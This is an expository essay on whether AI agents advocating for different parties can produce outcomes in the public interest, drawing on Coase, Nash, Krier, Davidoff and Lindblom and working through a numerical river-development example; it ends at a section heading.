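# Can AI agents that each represent a different party produce outcomes in the public interest?

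## AI agents as representatives, and tests for the public interest

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It can read messages, search for information, write to people and other programs, and take actions such as placing an order. Some agents work for one side in dealings between parties that want different things. One might haggle on behalf of someone selling a used snowboard, and another might put a firm's case to a regulator. An *advocate agent* is an AI agent instructed to advance the interests of one specified person, firm or group, called the *represented party*.

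Lawyers, estate agents and lobbyists have long represented clients, and people have argued for about as long over whether this benefits the public. AI agents reopen the argument partly because they could become cheap enough for almost anyone to have one. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out another reason, which is that they transact at scales and speeds that people cannot directly oversee. Some expect that free bargaining between everyone's agents will find the arrangements that suit people best. Others would have the agents argue before a public official who decides, or would rely on designed rules and neutral mediators. Sceptics reply that parties with representatives will settle matters at the expense of people who have none. These views are hard to compare without first defining what the agents are doing and what would count as success.

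### The parts of an advocate agent

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) uses the simplest technical description of an agent, which is a language model plus a written prompt. The prompt contains a private valuation, which states how much each possible outcome is worth to the party the agent represents. The agents take turns in a fixed order, exchanging a few fixed kinds of message (offer, counter-offer, accept, reject, disclose), until they agree or reach a stopping point. Failure to agree is also an outcome, and what a party gets in that case is its *fallback*.

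Besides a list of values, a usable prompt needs a goal, private information and limits on what the agent may agree to. An agent for a property developer might have the goal of getting permission for as many flats as possible by next spring. It might know, as the other side does not, that the developer's bank will withdraw its loan in June. It might also have to ask before agreeing to contribute more than two million pounds to a new road. The private information needs the most care, because the agent would weaken its client's position by revealing the June deadline and would be lying if it denied it.

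The underlying model need not favour any party. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long marketplace for employees at its San Francisco office, every agent ran on the company's own model, Claude. In December 2025 Claude interviewed the employees about what they might sell or buy, and each interview became a separate prompt for that person's agent. These instructions, rather than the model, put the buyers' and sellers' agents on opposite sides.

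A person's instructions to an agent can fail to reflect what they want. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies how AI could represent people's views, distinguishes preferences (what someone likes in the near term), goals (what they are trying to achieve in a given setting) and values (the principles they want respected along the way). For someone buying an electric car, a trade-off between price and battery range may be most of what the agent needs to know. For a law that phases out petrol cars, the same person has to weigh household costs against air quality and fairness, and a small misreading of their priorities can lead the agent to act very differently from how they would want. The agent therefore also needs a way to tell when to act alone and when to go back and ask.

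None of the technical standards for agents ensures that the resulting deals are good. Google announced its Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations had adopted it by 2026. The protocol standardises how agents find each other, delegate work and negotiate, but Albayaydh and Zhao observe that it contains no rule about whether the outcome of a negotiation is efficient or fair.

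### Pairs, joint decisions and hearings

The most familiar setting for such agents is trade between two parties. In Project Deal, each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and struck 186 deals, and the employees then brought in the goods. Tomašev and colleagues describe a case in which two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One person's agent gives way in return for a payment, which it can later spend on a request that matters more to its user. Either side can walk away from such a trade, so a deal that both agents understand properly should leave neither party worse off than it would have been without the deal. The worry is about *externalities*, the economic term for costs or benefits that fall on people who took no part in the decision. A sale of ping-pong balls has hardly any, but fast markets full of agents could have large ones. Tomašev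 and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that many people blame on automated trading, as a warning of how such markets might harm the wider economy.

Negotiation is harder when several parties must agree on a single decision that binds them all, such as a site plan or a shared budget, because none of them can make a separate deal that leaves the others unaffected. The agents need a rule for when an agreement is final. Unanimity gives every party a veto, while majority rule lets the agents for two of three parties agree to shift the burdens onto the third. Someone must also decide which parties are represented before the negotiation starts.

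Sometimes the agents only argue, and a judge, a planning committee or a minister decides. The Collective Intelligence Project imagines something similar for climate legislation, in which each citizen's agent receives a forecast of how a ban on petrol cars would affect that family's finances and health, and legislators learn under what conditions a constituency would accept the ban. A public decision-maker can consider people who have no agent representing them, while two bargaining agents have no instructions to do so. But much of the decision-maker's information will come from the parties that are represented, and their agents succeed by persuading, whether or not their arguments are sound.

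Real procedures often mix these. A developer may first bargain with a site's neighbours, and they may then defend their agreement together before the planning committee.

### What "in the public interest" could mean

*Where it all starts* (Bitonti, 2020) illustrates how hard it is to find a criterion for the public interest that does more than favour the causes one already supports. Its example is a White House press conference in December 1948, at which Harry Truman attacked Washington lobbyists. A journalist asked whether he would also oppose lobbyists who worked for his own programme, and Truman replied, to laughter, that one would probably call those people citizens appearing in the public interest. The paper distinguishes five conceptions of the public interest: formal, substantive, realist, aggregative and procedural.

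Any test of the public interest must first define who counts as the public. Maidment (2016), in *In the public interest?*, a study of planning in England's Peak District National Park, uses a definition from the American philosopher John Dewey. For Dewey, the public consists of the people whom a transaction affects indirectly, and seriously enough that those effects should be systematically looked after. A sale between two people is private as long as it affects only them. The public therefore changes in size from one decision to the next, and it can extend beyond a town's present citizens to future generations and, Maidment adds, to other species. Dewey's public is close to the idea of an *outsider*, someone affected by an outcome who has no agent in the process that produced it. Most measures of social welfare count the participants as well as the outsiders.

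One long-standing view treats the public interest as the sum of individual interests, measured by votes, market prices or estimates of costs and benefits. The philosopher Virginia Held, in her survey *The Public Interest and Individual Interests* (1970), called such views preponderance theories, because they hold that the public interest cannot conflict with the greater weight of individual interests. The view is appealing because nobody has to tell people what is good for them. However, a sum can justify severe harm to a few people if enough others gain a little. It also does not distinguish an interest in clean water from an interest in winning the contract to supply it.

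Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, offered a different account in the mid-1960s. He held that a policy is in the interest of farmers if it serves every farmer as a farmer, whatever else it does to them. Similarly, as Roxbee Cox (1973) explains the view in *The Appeal to the Public Interest*, a policy is in the public interest if it serves everyone as a member of the public, a role they all share. A factory owner may gain, as an owner, from dumping waste in a river. But as a member of the public who drinks from the river, the same person shares everyone else's interest in keeping it clean.

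Held objected that Barry's account gives no role to people's net interests, meaning their total gains minus their total losses. The factory owner might be much worse off overall under a ban on dumping, and net interest seems to be what any sensible person would base a claim on. Roxbee Cox's partial answer is that if a community adopts many policies, each in everyone's interest as a member of the public, the occasions when any one person loses overall will probably be scattered and tend to even out. Roxbee Cox admits an exception for policies that hand out money roughly in proportion to people's existing wealth, because the gaps then accumulate. Another defence of Barry is that hardly any policy is in everybody's net interest, so a definition that required it would leave the term with almost no use. *The common good* (2004), a chapter in a volume of essays for Barry, also supports his view,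 arguing that "the common good" can plausibly refer only to interests that people have as members of the public.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* describes two views of how citizens should treat sectional interests in public debate. On a "communal" conception, citizens debating a change in trade rules set aside its effects on their own industries and ask how it serves interests they all have, such as national security or a productive economy. On a "distributive" conception, they keep the sectional interests in view and apply some principle for dividing the benefits. An advocate agent's job is to press a sectional interest, so what it says can be useful input on the distributive view, but an agent following those instructions does not reason in the way the communal view requires. Many philosophers in the common-good tradition would see a defect in a society where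 people filled public roles purely for private reward, even if the results were good.

Under the procedural meaning, the public interest is whatever emerges when the people concerned debate a matter on fair terms and look for a consensus. This definition is attractive where people disagree about values and nobody can claim to know the answer in advance. Maidment objects that, in practice, some of the people a decision affects cannot take part, however open the process is. A plan with consequences across the globe and into the distant future affects more people than any meeting could include. There is also a logical difficulty. *Deliberating About the Public Interest* argues that people can deliberate about the public interest only if they could in principle identify it independently of their deliberations. If the meeting's verdict is right by definition, then a participant who warns during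 the debate that a proposal would be bad for the public has made a claim that the others cannot check.

A more modest reading seems to withstand both objections: a fair procedure is good evidence about the public interest, but is not the public interest itself. *Realizing the public interest* quotes a passage in a similar spirit, according to which decision-makers should examine all preferences impartially, seek as comprehensive a compromise as they can, and remember that they may have missed some interests and that something better may be possible.

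### Six tests and a building by a river

These meanings are too vague to judge an agreement by, so economists, philosophers and computer scientists use more precise tests. An invented example shows how the tests differ. A developer wants to build beside a river. The developer, the site's neighbours and the city each have an advocate agent. People downstream, where the building could make floods worse, have no agent. The parties can leave the land as it is, which gives everybody 0, or adopt one of three plans. Plan A is the largest and has the least flood protection. Plan B is smaller. Plan C is smaller still and includes a wetland that would make floods less likely than they are today. The figures are gains and losses relative to the present, on a common scale.

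| | Developer | Neighbours | City | Downstream residents (no agent) | Sum, three present | Product, three present | Sum, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A | 9 | 2 | 4 | −9 | 15 | 72 | 6 |
| Plan B | 5 | 4 | 4 | −3 | 13 | 80 | 10 |
| Plan C | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 36 | 12 |

Assume that the parties cannot pay one another, an assumption that defenders of free bargaining would want to relax.

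The most cautious test is whether a change is a *Pareto improvement* for a named group, meaning that at least one member gains and no member loses. For the three parties present, every plan is a Pareto improvement on no project, but for all four groups only plan C is. The test's great advantage is that nobody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, but it leaves many choices open. It cannot rank A against B, since the developer does better under A and the neighbours do better under B. The result also depends on the starting point. If the land is vacant, plan C passes for all four groups. Once the three parties have signed plan B, a switch to plan C fails because three of the four groups would lose, so the people downstream are left with their −3.

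A sum can always rank the plans, but the ranking depends on who is counted. The *joint gains* are the total improvement over the fallbacks for the parties present, and they are 15 for plan A, 13 for plan B and 10 for plan C. *Social welfare* measures how well everyone affected does, including outsiders. If it is measured by a plain sum, the order reverses, with 12 for plan C, 10 for plan B and 6 for plan A. The two measures are easy to confuse. Albayaydh and Zhao describe efficiency as the maximisation of social welfare, but their formula adds up only the negotiating agents' valuations and divides by the best total those agents could have reached. Plan A would get a perfect score of 1 even though it causes the worst floods downstream.

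Adding up gains and losses also leaves out who gains and who loses. Even plan A passes against vacant land when all four groups are counted, because the winners gain 15 and the losers lose 9. The economist J. R. Hicks, whom Roxbee Cox quotes, defended a rule of this sort in 1940–41. He argued that a community should make every change whose gainers could more than compensate the losers, whether or not they do, and that after enough time almost everybody would probably be better off. Roxbee Cox replies that the inequalities might just as well persist as cancel out. That doubt seems fair, because people who live downstream of one project also live downstream of the next.

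The choice of scale alone can also decide the result. Dividing the developer's figures by three, on the grounds that money means less to a rich firm, makes the three parties' total higher for plan B (about 9.7) than for plan A (9).

The bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 avoids this last problem. It selects the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. If party *i* gets *uᵢ* from an agreement and *dᵢ* without one, the rule for three parties is to maximise (*u₁* − *d₁*)(*u₂* − *d₂*)(*u₃* − *d₃*) among the outcomes that leave no party below its fallback. Rescaling one party's figures multiplies every product by the same number, so the ranking does not change. The rule also favours balanced gains, because one small gain makes the whole product smaller. Plan B wins with 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, ahead of 72 for plan A and 36 for plan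 C. Nash derived the rule for two parties from a few axioms about rational agreement. Albayaydh and Zhao note that Ariel Rubinstein reached essentially the same division in 1982 from a model in which two players take turns making offers and lose something by delay. The rule is therefore as much a forecast of what able bargainers will do as a standard of fairness.

The product takes the parties' fallbacks as given. Suppose the developer has another site worth 4. The developer's gains from the three plans then shrink to 5, 1 and 0, and the products become 40, 16 and 0. The solution moves from plan B to plan A, which gives the neighbours least, even though nothing about the river or the neighbours has changed.

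One can instead judge an outcome by the position of whoever does worst, a test associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Among the three parties present, this favours plan B, where the lowest gain is 4, against 3 under plan C and 2 under plan A. Among all four groups, it favours plan C and ranks having no project above plans A and B. The test does not account for how much everyone else gives up for a small gain at the bottom. Using Rawls's name here could also mislead, because his difference principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, concerns the life prospects of people born into different positions in society, whereas the table records only the changes from a single project. If the people downstream owned holiday villas and the neighbours were poor tenants, the lowest number in a row would not identify the worst-off people.

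Research on fair division often uses *envy-freeness*, the condition that nobody, judging by their own standards, would prefer another's share to their own. It works well for dividing separate things, such as the items in an inheritance or hours on a shared machine. It fits the river example badly because everybody has to live with the same plan, and the table does not show what the developer's profit would be worth to the neighbours if they had it. Where the test does apply, it allows waste, since nobody envies anybody when they all get nothing. Albayaydh and Zhao's definition also compares only the negotiating agents with one another, so it leaves out anyone outside the negotiation.

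The last test is whether the affected people who were not present would accept the outcome if asked. The downstream residents would presumably reject plans A and B and accept plan C. The result depends on what acceptance means. If people accept only what leaves them no worse off, anyone with even the smallest loss has a veto, and few railways would pass the test. If the test is what they would accept on reflection, as members of the public in Barry's sense, they might accept some losses, but somebody else has to judge what they would say. People who are not yet born cannot be asked at all. Maidment also asks whether people can always know what is truly in their interest.

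When everyone is counted, the sum and the no-harm condition both select plan C, but only because plan B does a fair amount of damage. If plan B took half a point from the downstream residents instead of three, its total would be 12.5, above plan C's 12, even though those residents would still lose. People who understand the public interest as total welfare would then build plan B, while people who think it wrong to impose an uncompensated loss on outsiders would reject it. Better negotiation would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about values.

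The figures in the table show no such disagreement, yet the three agents would still go wrong, even if each knew exactly what its party wanted, none of them lied, and together they examined every option. All three parties prefer plan B to plan C (5, 4 and 4 against 4, 3 and 3), so competent agents will discard plan C at once and choose between A and B, both of which harm the people downstream. More capable agents would do this faster. A different standard of fairness among the three parties would not rescue plan C, because plan A has the highest total, while plan B has the highest product and the best result for the worst-off party. Nor would a mechanism, a set of rules that turns what the agents say or bid into a decision, if it took account of only those three parties. Even a perfect bargain among the parties present can fail the public, and this one fails because the people downstream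 were not represented.

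## The case for bargaining between everyone's agents

An obvious way to help the people downstream is to give them an agent too and let everyone's agents bargain freely. Supporters of this approach accept that deals can hurt outsiders. They think outsiders usually stay out because taking part costs more than it is worth, and that AI agents could bring that cost close to zero. Their argument starts from a paper published in 1960, and much of the dispute is about what that paper assumed.

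### Cattle, crops and the Coase theorem

When Ronald Coase published *The Problem of Social Cost* in 1960, most economists followed A. C. Pigou in thinking that the state should make the owner of a smoky factory pay for the damage, tax the smoke, or keep factories away from houses. Coase objected that stopping the smoke also harms the factory's owner and customers, so the problem is to avoid the more serious of the two harms.

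Coase's main example is a farmer whose neighbour raises cattle, with no fence between them. One steer destroys a ton of crops a year, two destroy three tons and three destroy six. A ton is worth $1, so the third steer does $3 of extra damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the third steer is worth keeping only if it brings in more than $3 after other costs. If the law instead lets cattle wander, the farmer would pay up to $3 a year for the herd to stay at two, and a cattle-raiser who keeps the third steer gives up that money. The third steer costs its owner $3 under either law, so the law affects who pays whom but not whether the steer is kept.

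This works only if somebody holds a right before bargaining starts, called the *default right*, because nobody can buy a right without knowing whose it is. Bargaining must also cost nothing, which Coase called a very unrealistic assumption. People have to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. These *transaction costs* prevent many deals that would benefit both sides. Where smoke bothers many people, Coase thought that government regulation might well do better than the market. He also set aside questions of equity, including whether the farmer or the cattle-raiser deserved the money.

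The name "Coase theorem" came later, from a 1966 textbook by George Stigler. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, found dozens of versions, many inconsistent with one another, and arrived at one that is valid. If agents are rational and transactions cost nothing, they will allocate resources efficiently, leaving no Pareto improvement, whoever has the rights at the start. To conclude that the parties will also reach the *same* allocation whoever holds the rights, as they do in the cattle example, Medema adds two conditions. Roughly, an extra pound must matter equally to everyone, however much they already have, and a lack of wealth must not limit what people can bid.

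*The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü, 2025) also shows that some readings of the theorem are false. It credits the economist Leonid Hurwicz with proving that the same-allocation claim depends on each person's utility taking the form *v*(*Q*) + *m*, where *Q* is the amount of the disputed thing and *m* is money. Someone with such preferences would pay no more for clean air after winning the lottery than before, and few people are like that when the sums are large.

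### A negotiator for everyone

The best-known recent version of the argument is *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* by Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote it in a personal capacity. It combines Coase with the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that no official can know how much each household minds a noise or needs a parking space, because people reveal such things mainly through what they choose. Governments have had to decide these matters anyway, since millions of people could not find one another, state their terms and enforce the results, so they made blunt rules, which special interests learned to exploit. If agents can find the parties, negotiate and enforce agreements for pennies, the main reason for the blunt rules disappears.

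If a family's child has asthma, their agent could announce a high price for driving a diesel lorry down their street. A delivery lorry's agent would compare the fees that the street's residents ask with the cost of a detour, then pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needed the fastest route to hospital, everyone's agents would drop their prices at once, because the residents want that neighbour to get through. A ban on diesel would block trivial and urgent trips alike. Krier makes a similar point about a London scheme that closed residential streets to cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants. Under agent bargaining, a taxi could pay to drive through.

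Lower bargaining costs should help most when many scattered people are affected. Krier observes that a multinational polluter is more likely to get away with a monstrosity in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, even if it does more harm in the favela. A single poor resident has little bargaining power, and organising thousands of them is expensive. But the agents of 10,000 residents could respond to a factory's plans by forming a coalition almost instantly and naming one price for accepting the pollution. This is the essay's most important claim for the public interest, because people now left out of the bargaining would be represented in it.

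Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder, writes that AI is collapsing Coasean transaction costs and looks forward to a world of many agents that each represent someone faithfully. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, apply the idea of bargaining agents to AI companies' use of copyrighted work. They count about 280 licensing deals between rightsholders and AI companies by April 2026. News Corp's deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million, enough to cover the legal fees, but an illustrator whose pictures might earn a few pounds cannot afford a lawyer. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that agents negotiate access, credit and payment for such people, under supervision because they expect the agents sometimes to miscoordinate, come into conflict or collude.

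Simple bargaining agents are already on people's phones. Meta's free app Muse can negotiate deals and make phone calls for its user, according to The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies*. The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes Muse offering to call an internet provider and ask for the retention team, hoping for a lower bill. This is much simpler than setting a price on diesel fumes, but many people would not have bothered to negotiate their bill before.

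### What economists expect from cheap bargaining

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity?*, but they agree that agents could dramatically reduce the costs of searching, bargaining and contracting. People settle partly because their time is scarce, whereas an agent is limited mainly by computing power. In January 2026, it could start negotiating a holiday rental for summer 2027 and keep up talks with many owners at once. Agents could also make better market rules practical. In deferred acceptance, for example, people on each side of a market rank those on the other, and the procedure matches them so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Hardly any job market uses it, partly because nobody wants to rank a thousand employers. An agent that knew its user's tastes could produce the ranking.

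Agents that save each person effort can leave people worse off as a group. If an agent can write a tailored cover letter with no effort from the applicant, employers receive a flood of applications and find it harder to pick the right candidate. The effort of writing one used to be a sign that the applicant wanted the job. A reader made the same objection in the comments on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute. Firms may also make their prices more confusing in response to agents that help people shop. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to wipe out price differences between sellers, which largely did not happen. They leave open whether agents will make people better off overall or merely move money from one group to another.

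A Coasean would answer the flood of applications by charging for them. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to do something similar, and mention a feature from the internet company Cloudflare that lets website owners charge agents for crawling their pages. This seems reasonable, but Cloudflare's charge works because the company sits between the website and its visitors and can turn away those who do not pay. Nobody occupies that position for most of the harms that Krier has in mind. The newsletter Knowledge Problem makes a related point: when agents lower some transaction costs, other costs become the main constraint. People often discover what they want only by seeing results, and easier communication does not speed that up very much.

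*Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild's published discussion of the chapter, argues that agents should be compared with people negotiating on their own, who also have a vague idea of their preferences. Some of the objections instead compare agents with a perfect negotiator. Rothschild worries more that a few large platforms could allow agents to deal only inside their own systems, and would then keep much of the gain.

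### The river plans with payments

If the parties in the river example can pay one another, and the figures are treated as money, the developer, the neighbours and the city care about their combined total, since they can divide it as they like. Plan A gives them 15, against 13 for plan B and 10 for plan C. The neighbours get 2 more from plan B, but the developer gets 4 more from plan A and can pay them 3 to agree. Payments therefore make the people downstream worse off. They lose 9 under plan A, compared with 3 under plan B, which was the Nash bargaining solution without payments.

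If the downstream residents gain an agent but no right to stop the project, the agent can offer the other three groups a payment to move from plan A to plan C. The move would lower their total by 5 (from 15 to 10) and raise the downstream residents' by 11 (from −9 to 2), so any payment between 5 and 11 leaves both sides better off than plan A. Capable agents should settle on plan C rather than plan B, because the total for all four groups is 12 under plan C and only 10 under plan B. On this measure Coase was right, and the agent has done a great deal of good. But after making the payment, the downstream residents end up between −3 and −9, which is worse than if nobody had built anything.

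If the downstream residents instead have a default right not to be harmed, plan A would require at least 9 in compensation and leave the other three parties with at most 6. Those three do better with plan C, which harms nobody and gives them 10. They might still persuade the residents to contribute up to 2 towards the wetland by threatening to build plan B and pay the 3 in compensation it would require. At worst, the residents would end up with 0.

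| Position of the downstream residents | Plan | They pay | Total for the other three | Their own result | Sum, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | A | 0 | 15 | −9 | 6 |
| An agent, but no right | C | 5 to 11 | 15 to 21 | −9 to −3 | 12 |
| An agent and a right not to be harmed | C | 0 to 2 | 10 to 12 | 0 to 2 | 12 |

With an agent, the residents get the same building and the same wetland whether or not they have the right, but the right is worth at least 3 to them and could be worth 11. The deal can therefore be efficient without being fair, however well their agent negotiates. A better agent might get the payment down from 11 to 5, but not below 5, because the other three would rather build plan A than accept less.

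The result also assumes that the residents can afford to pay. If they can raise only 4, they can't pay for plan C. They could pay the others to switch from plan A to plan B, which costs the others 2, and the bargaining would stop there. Economists would still call this efficient in the narrow sense, since no further deal that the residents could afford would benefit everyone. But the total is now 10 instead of 12, and three-year-old children downstream have wetter feet because their parents are poor. If the same families had held the right, they would have had plan C. Medema's version of the theorem includes a condition about wealth for this reason.

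A cruder problem arises if harmful plans are easy to announce. Where the residents have no right, the developer gains by proposing something even worse than plan A and accepting money to drop it. Coase noticed that a cattle-raiser might enlarge the herd to extract a bigger payment from the farmer, and correctly replied that this does not affect the final size of the herd. But it does affect who pays, and an agent that can draft a hundred alarming planning applications in a morning makes the tactic much easier.

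### Default rights and the power to pay

Krier accepts most of this. He calls the initial allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", and gives the example of a poor farmer who needs cash and so sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory. He adds that people tend to ask far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, so rights often stay with their original holders. He proposes starting with the rights that centuries of court decisions have established and changing them through democratic politics, which agents could improve by telling governments in more detail what citizens want.

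Starting from existing rights is sensible in practice, since no society could redistribute every entitlement before bargaining begins. But any unfairness in those rights then carries over into the bargaining. In some places, for example, the law will not let people downstream object to a building that worsens floods. An agent would then give them a way to buy protection that others might think they should have had for free.

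When the coalition of 10,000 residents names its price for accepting the pollution, it assumes that the residents can refuse it. Suppose instead that the factory has the right to pollute. Its extra emissions cost each resident $100, or $1 million in total, and earn the factory $600,000, so the residents should pay it to stop. If each paid $60, each would come out $40 ahead. But a resident who paid nothing while the others paid would come out $100 ahead, so an agent loyal to that resident has a reason not to pay. The residents could agree to pay only if everybody does, but then each can hold out for a smaller share. Fast communication does not remove either temptation, and *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that bargaining among many firms fails for a similar reason, even when it is costless.

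Krier points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, expects the same of agents, and suggests that governments or charities could pay for basic ones. A poor family would still have less money to bid with, so he also proposes a second kind of negotiation in which everyone has an equal vote. He would use prices for commercial matters such as delivery routes and votes for community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. The distinction is appealing but hard to apply. Later in the essay, when a developer wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area, the developer's agent settles the matter by finding the price at which every homeowner would agree. If even Krier's own example of neighbourhood character is settled by price, people who would do better in a vote have reason to worry about who decides which matters are put to one.

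### Testing the homeowners' club

If every homeowner has to agree to the ugly building, one of them can hold up the deal for the rest by demanding an absurd sum. Krier's solution is a voluntary bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. If the deal goes through, every owner receives the same price. Krier claims that owners then do best by entering their true minimum, because overstating it risks losing the deal and does not raise the payment.

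Krier's claim fails for the owner whose stated minimum sets the price. Suppose two owners have true minimums of 10 and 20, and a developer will pay up to 60 in total. The lowest common price both owners will accept is the higher of their stated minimums. If both are honest, each receives 20 and the developer pays 40. If the second owner states 29 instead, each receives 29 and the developer pays 58, still under 60, so the second owner gains 9 by exaggerating. The claim does hold for the first owner, who gains nothing by stating 15 instead of 10.

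Krier is right that exaggeration is risky when the owner doesn't know the developer's limit, but it can still increase the owner's expected gain. Suppose the second owner knows that the other's minimum is lower, and thinks the developer's limit is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 80. An honest report of 20 guarantees a deal but leaves the second owner no better off than refusing. A report of *s* succeeds with probability (40 − *s*)/20 and brings a gain of *s* − 20, so the expected gain peaks at 5, when *s* = 30. The deal then fails half the time, although the owners' true minimums add up to only 30 and the developer would always have paid at least 40.

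A common price can prevent a sale even when everyone is honest. Imagine a hundred owners, of whom ninety-nine would accept 10 and one, who grew up in the house, would accept 50. Their minimums add up to 1,040. If everyone must receive the same price, the developer has to pay 5,000, and a developer willing to pay at most 3,000 will walk away.

To make honesty safe, the club has to ensure that an owner's report cannot change the price that owner receives. The simplest way is to fix the price beforehand, perhaps with an outside valuation, and ask each owner to say yes or no. At 25 each, both of the original owners accept, the developer pays 50, and neither owner has a reason to lie. At 18 each, the second owner refuses. At 35 each, the developer refuses because the total is 70. Each refusal blocks a deal that could have benefited all three. Cleverer rules can save some of these deals, but economists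 have proved that in general no voluntary scheme that pays for itself can guarantee every worthwhile deal when people keep their valuations private.

Krier offers two further safeguards against owners who hold out. One is a self-assessed tax, as proposed by the economist Arnold Harberger, under which owners regularly pay a percentage of whatever value they claim. At 10 per cent a year, stating 29 instead of 20 costs the second owner an extra 0.9 annually but brings in an extra 9 if the developer buys, so exaggerating still pays when a sale is likely within ten years. A steeper tax would deter exaggeration, but would fall hardest on honest people who are very attached to their homes. The other safeguard requires any group that vetoes a project to compensate the wider public for the benefits it loses, such as lower rents. This may be good policy, but it settles part of the dispute by changing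 the default right, because an owner who has to pay for saying no has a much weaker right than before.

### What Krier leaves to the state

Private parties can take a broken contract to court, but no higher authority can make a government keep its promises. The economist Daron Acemoglu discusses this problem under the name of the political Coase theorem. A ruler may promise to respect a bargain and later seize the proceeds, and everyone knows this in advance. Krier concedes that the problem is tricky, but argues that public records of agent negotiations would make theft easier to see and that automated audits could catch corruption. Both should help where voters or judges can punish the abuses they see, but offer little protection elsewhere.

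Ordinary enforcement also depends on the state. Escrow and reputation scores could deal with many small debts, but Krier says a company that refuses to pay its clean-air fee must face a court. Another reader of the essay doubted that this would be enough, since someone with a more powerful agent might cheat the payment system or bribe the enforcer. Krier's general reply about cheap agents does not fully answer this objection, because large differences between agents could persist even if everyone had a fairly good one.

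The largest exception is catastrophe, which Krier says agent bargaining can do little about. A person who wants to release a deadly pathogen has no interest in a fair price for refraining, and the victims could never be compensated. Krier wants the state to prohibit such acts outright, as part of its basic duty to protect people from violence. The state would also define property rights, enforce contracts and run the criminal courts, but would leave most everyday conflicts over noise, fumes and views to the agents. He describes this as the state moving from central planner to "framework guarantor".

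The flood in the river example falls somewhere between a blocked view and a pathogen. A payment could make up for a damp cellar every few years, but if the flood could drown people, many would want it forbidden no matter how much money was offered. The agents cannot settle which kind of flood it is by bargaining, because what each of them can demand depends on the answer, so somebody has to decide before they begin.

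## The case for advocates arguing before a public decision-maker

A planning committee could decide which kind of flood it is. The advocate agents would argue before the committee instead of making a deal, and the committee could refuse plan B even if the developer, the neighbours and the city all wanted it. People who favour this arrangement expect the agents to be biased, but they think partisans look harder for evidence than neutral officials do, and that each side will find the weak points in the other's case. The result depends heavily on the committee, especially on how it treats issues nobody raises.

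### Rival plans for the same city

In the mid-1960s an American city's planning agency normally wrote a single comprehensive plan, which residents could support or oppose. Davidoff (1965), in *Advocacy and Pluralism in Planning*, proposed that planners should also work for chambers of commerce, trade unions, neighbourhood associations and anti-poverty councils, and write a rival plan for each. Davidoff had trained in law as well as planning, and thought each plan should read a little like a legal brief, with reasons for its own proposals and against the others.

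Officials who must invent alternatives to their own plan tend to do it half-heartedly. A group that wants its plan built will work out the details, and the public agency has to improve its own plan to compete. Critics also have to propose an alternative instead of only objecting. Davidoff expected the research to improve too, because a rival planner has the skill and the motive to notice, for example, that a traffic forecast depends on a convenient assumption.

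Poor families who stood to lose their homes to urban renewal needed such help most. They could object, but they could not answer the planners in technical language. Davidoff compared them to defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, and suggested that foundations or the federal government might pay for the help. In at least one case, a planner's help had already led to a renewal scheme that would displace far fewer families. AI agents could make this help very cheap, and researchers have begun to try them on real planning questions.

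Davidoff also noticed that many groups would rather not publish a plan, because lobbyists and politicians find it easier to make deals when they have not revealed their positions. Public argument has an advantage over private bargaining because outsiders can at least read a published plan.

But the proposal shares a problem with the procedural view of the public interest. Davidoff held that the proper policy is whatever the deciding body declares proper, so nobody could show that the rival plans had led officials to a better choice. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that advocates may be good at supplying facts that officials should have. People who disagree about how much a wetland matters can still agree that the committee should know how much water it would hold.

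Marris (1994), in *Advocacy Planning as a Bridge Between the Professional and the Political*, raises another difficulty, which is that democratic politics differs from legal advocacy. A judge has to hear a weak party's evidence and give reasons for the verdict, whereas a councillor who has heard the same evidence can simply decide by counting votes.

### Lindblom and partisans without a judge

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, thought that partisans could produce sensible policy with nobody in charge. In writings from 1959 and 1965, he described a process he called partisan mutual adjustment, in which each agency, firm or pressure group pursues its own limited aims and reacts to what the others do. A highway department that ignores parks will soon get complaints from the parks department and park users, and it may move a planned road to avoid a fight. Nobody has to keep the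 whole public interest in mind, which Lindblom thought no one could do.

This resembles Krier's argument for bargaining agents, but Lindblom's partisans use votes, publicity and appeals to the law as well as payments, so a group with little money may still have some influence. The account holds only if someone looks after every important value. In the river example, a water authority might do this for the people downstream, if one exists and has the staff. Lindblom later grew less hopeful, arguing in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in politics because governments depend on firms for jobs and investment.

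Davidoff criticised Lindblom on different grounds. A textbook by Lindblom and Robert Dahl suggested that technical problems had largely replaced the great issues of economic organisation, and Davidoff replied that no technique can determine what share of a society's wealth each class should have. Davidoff and Lindblom nevertheless both relied on partisans to raise considerations that a central planner would miss. Economists later worked out the conditions under which partisans will do this.

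### When interested parties reveal what they know

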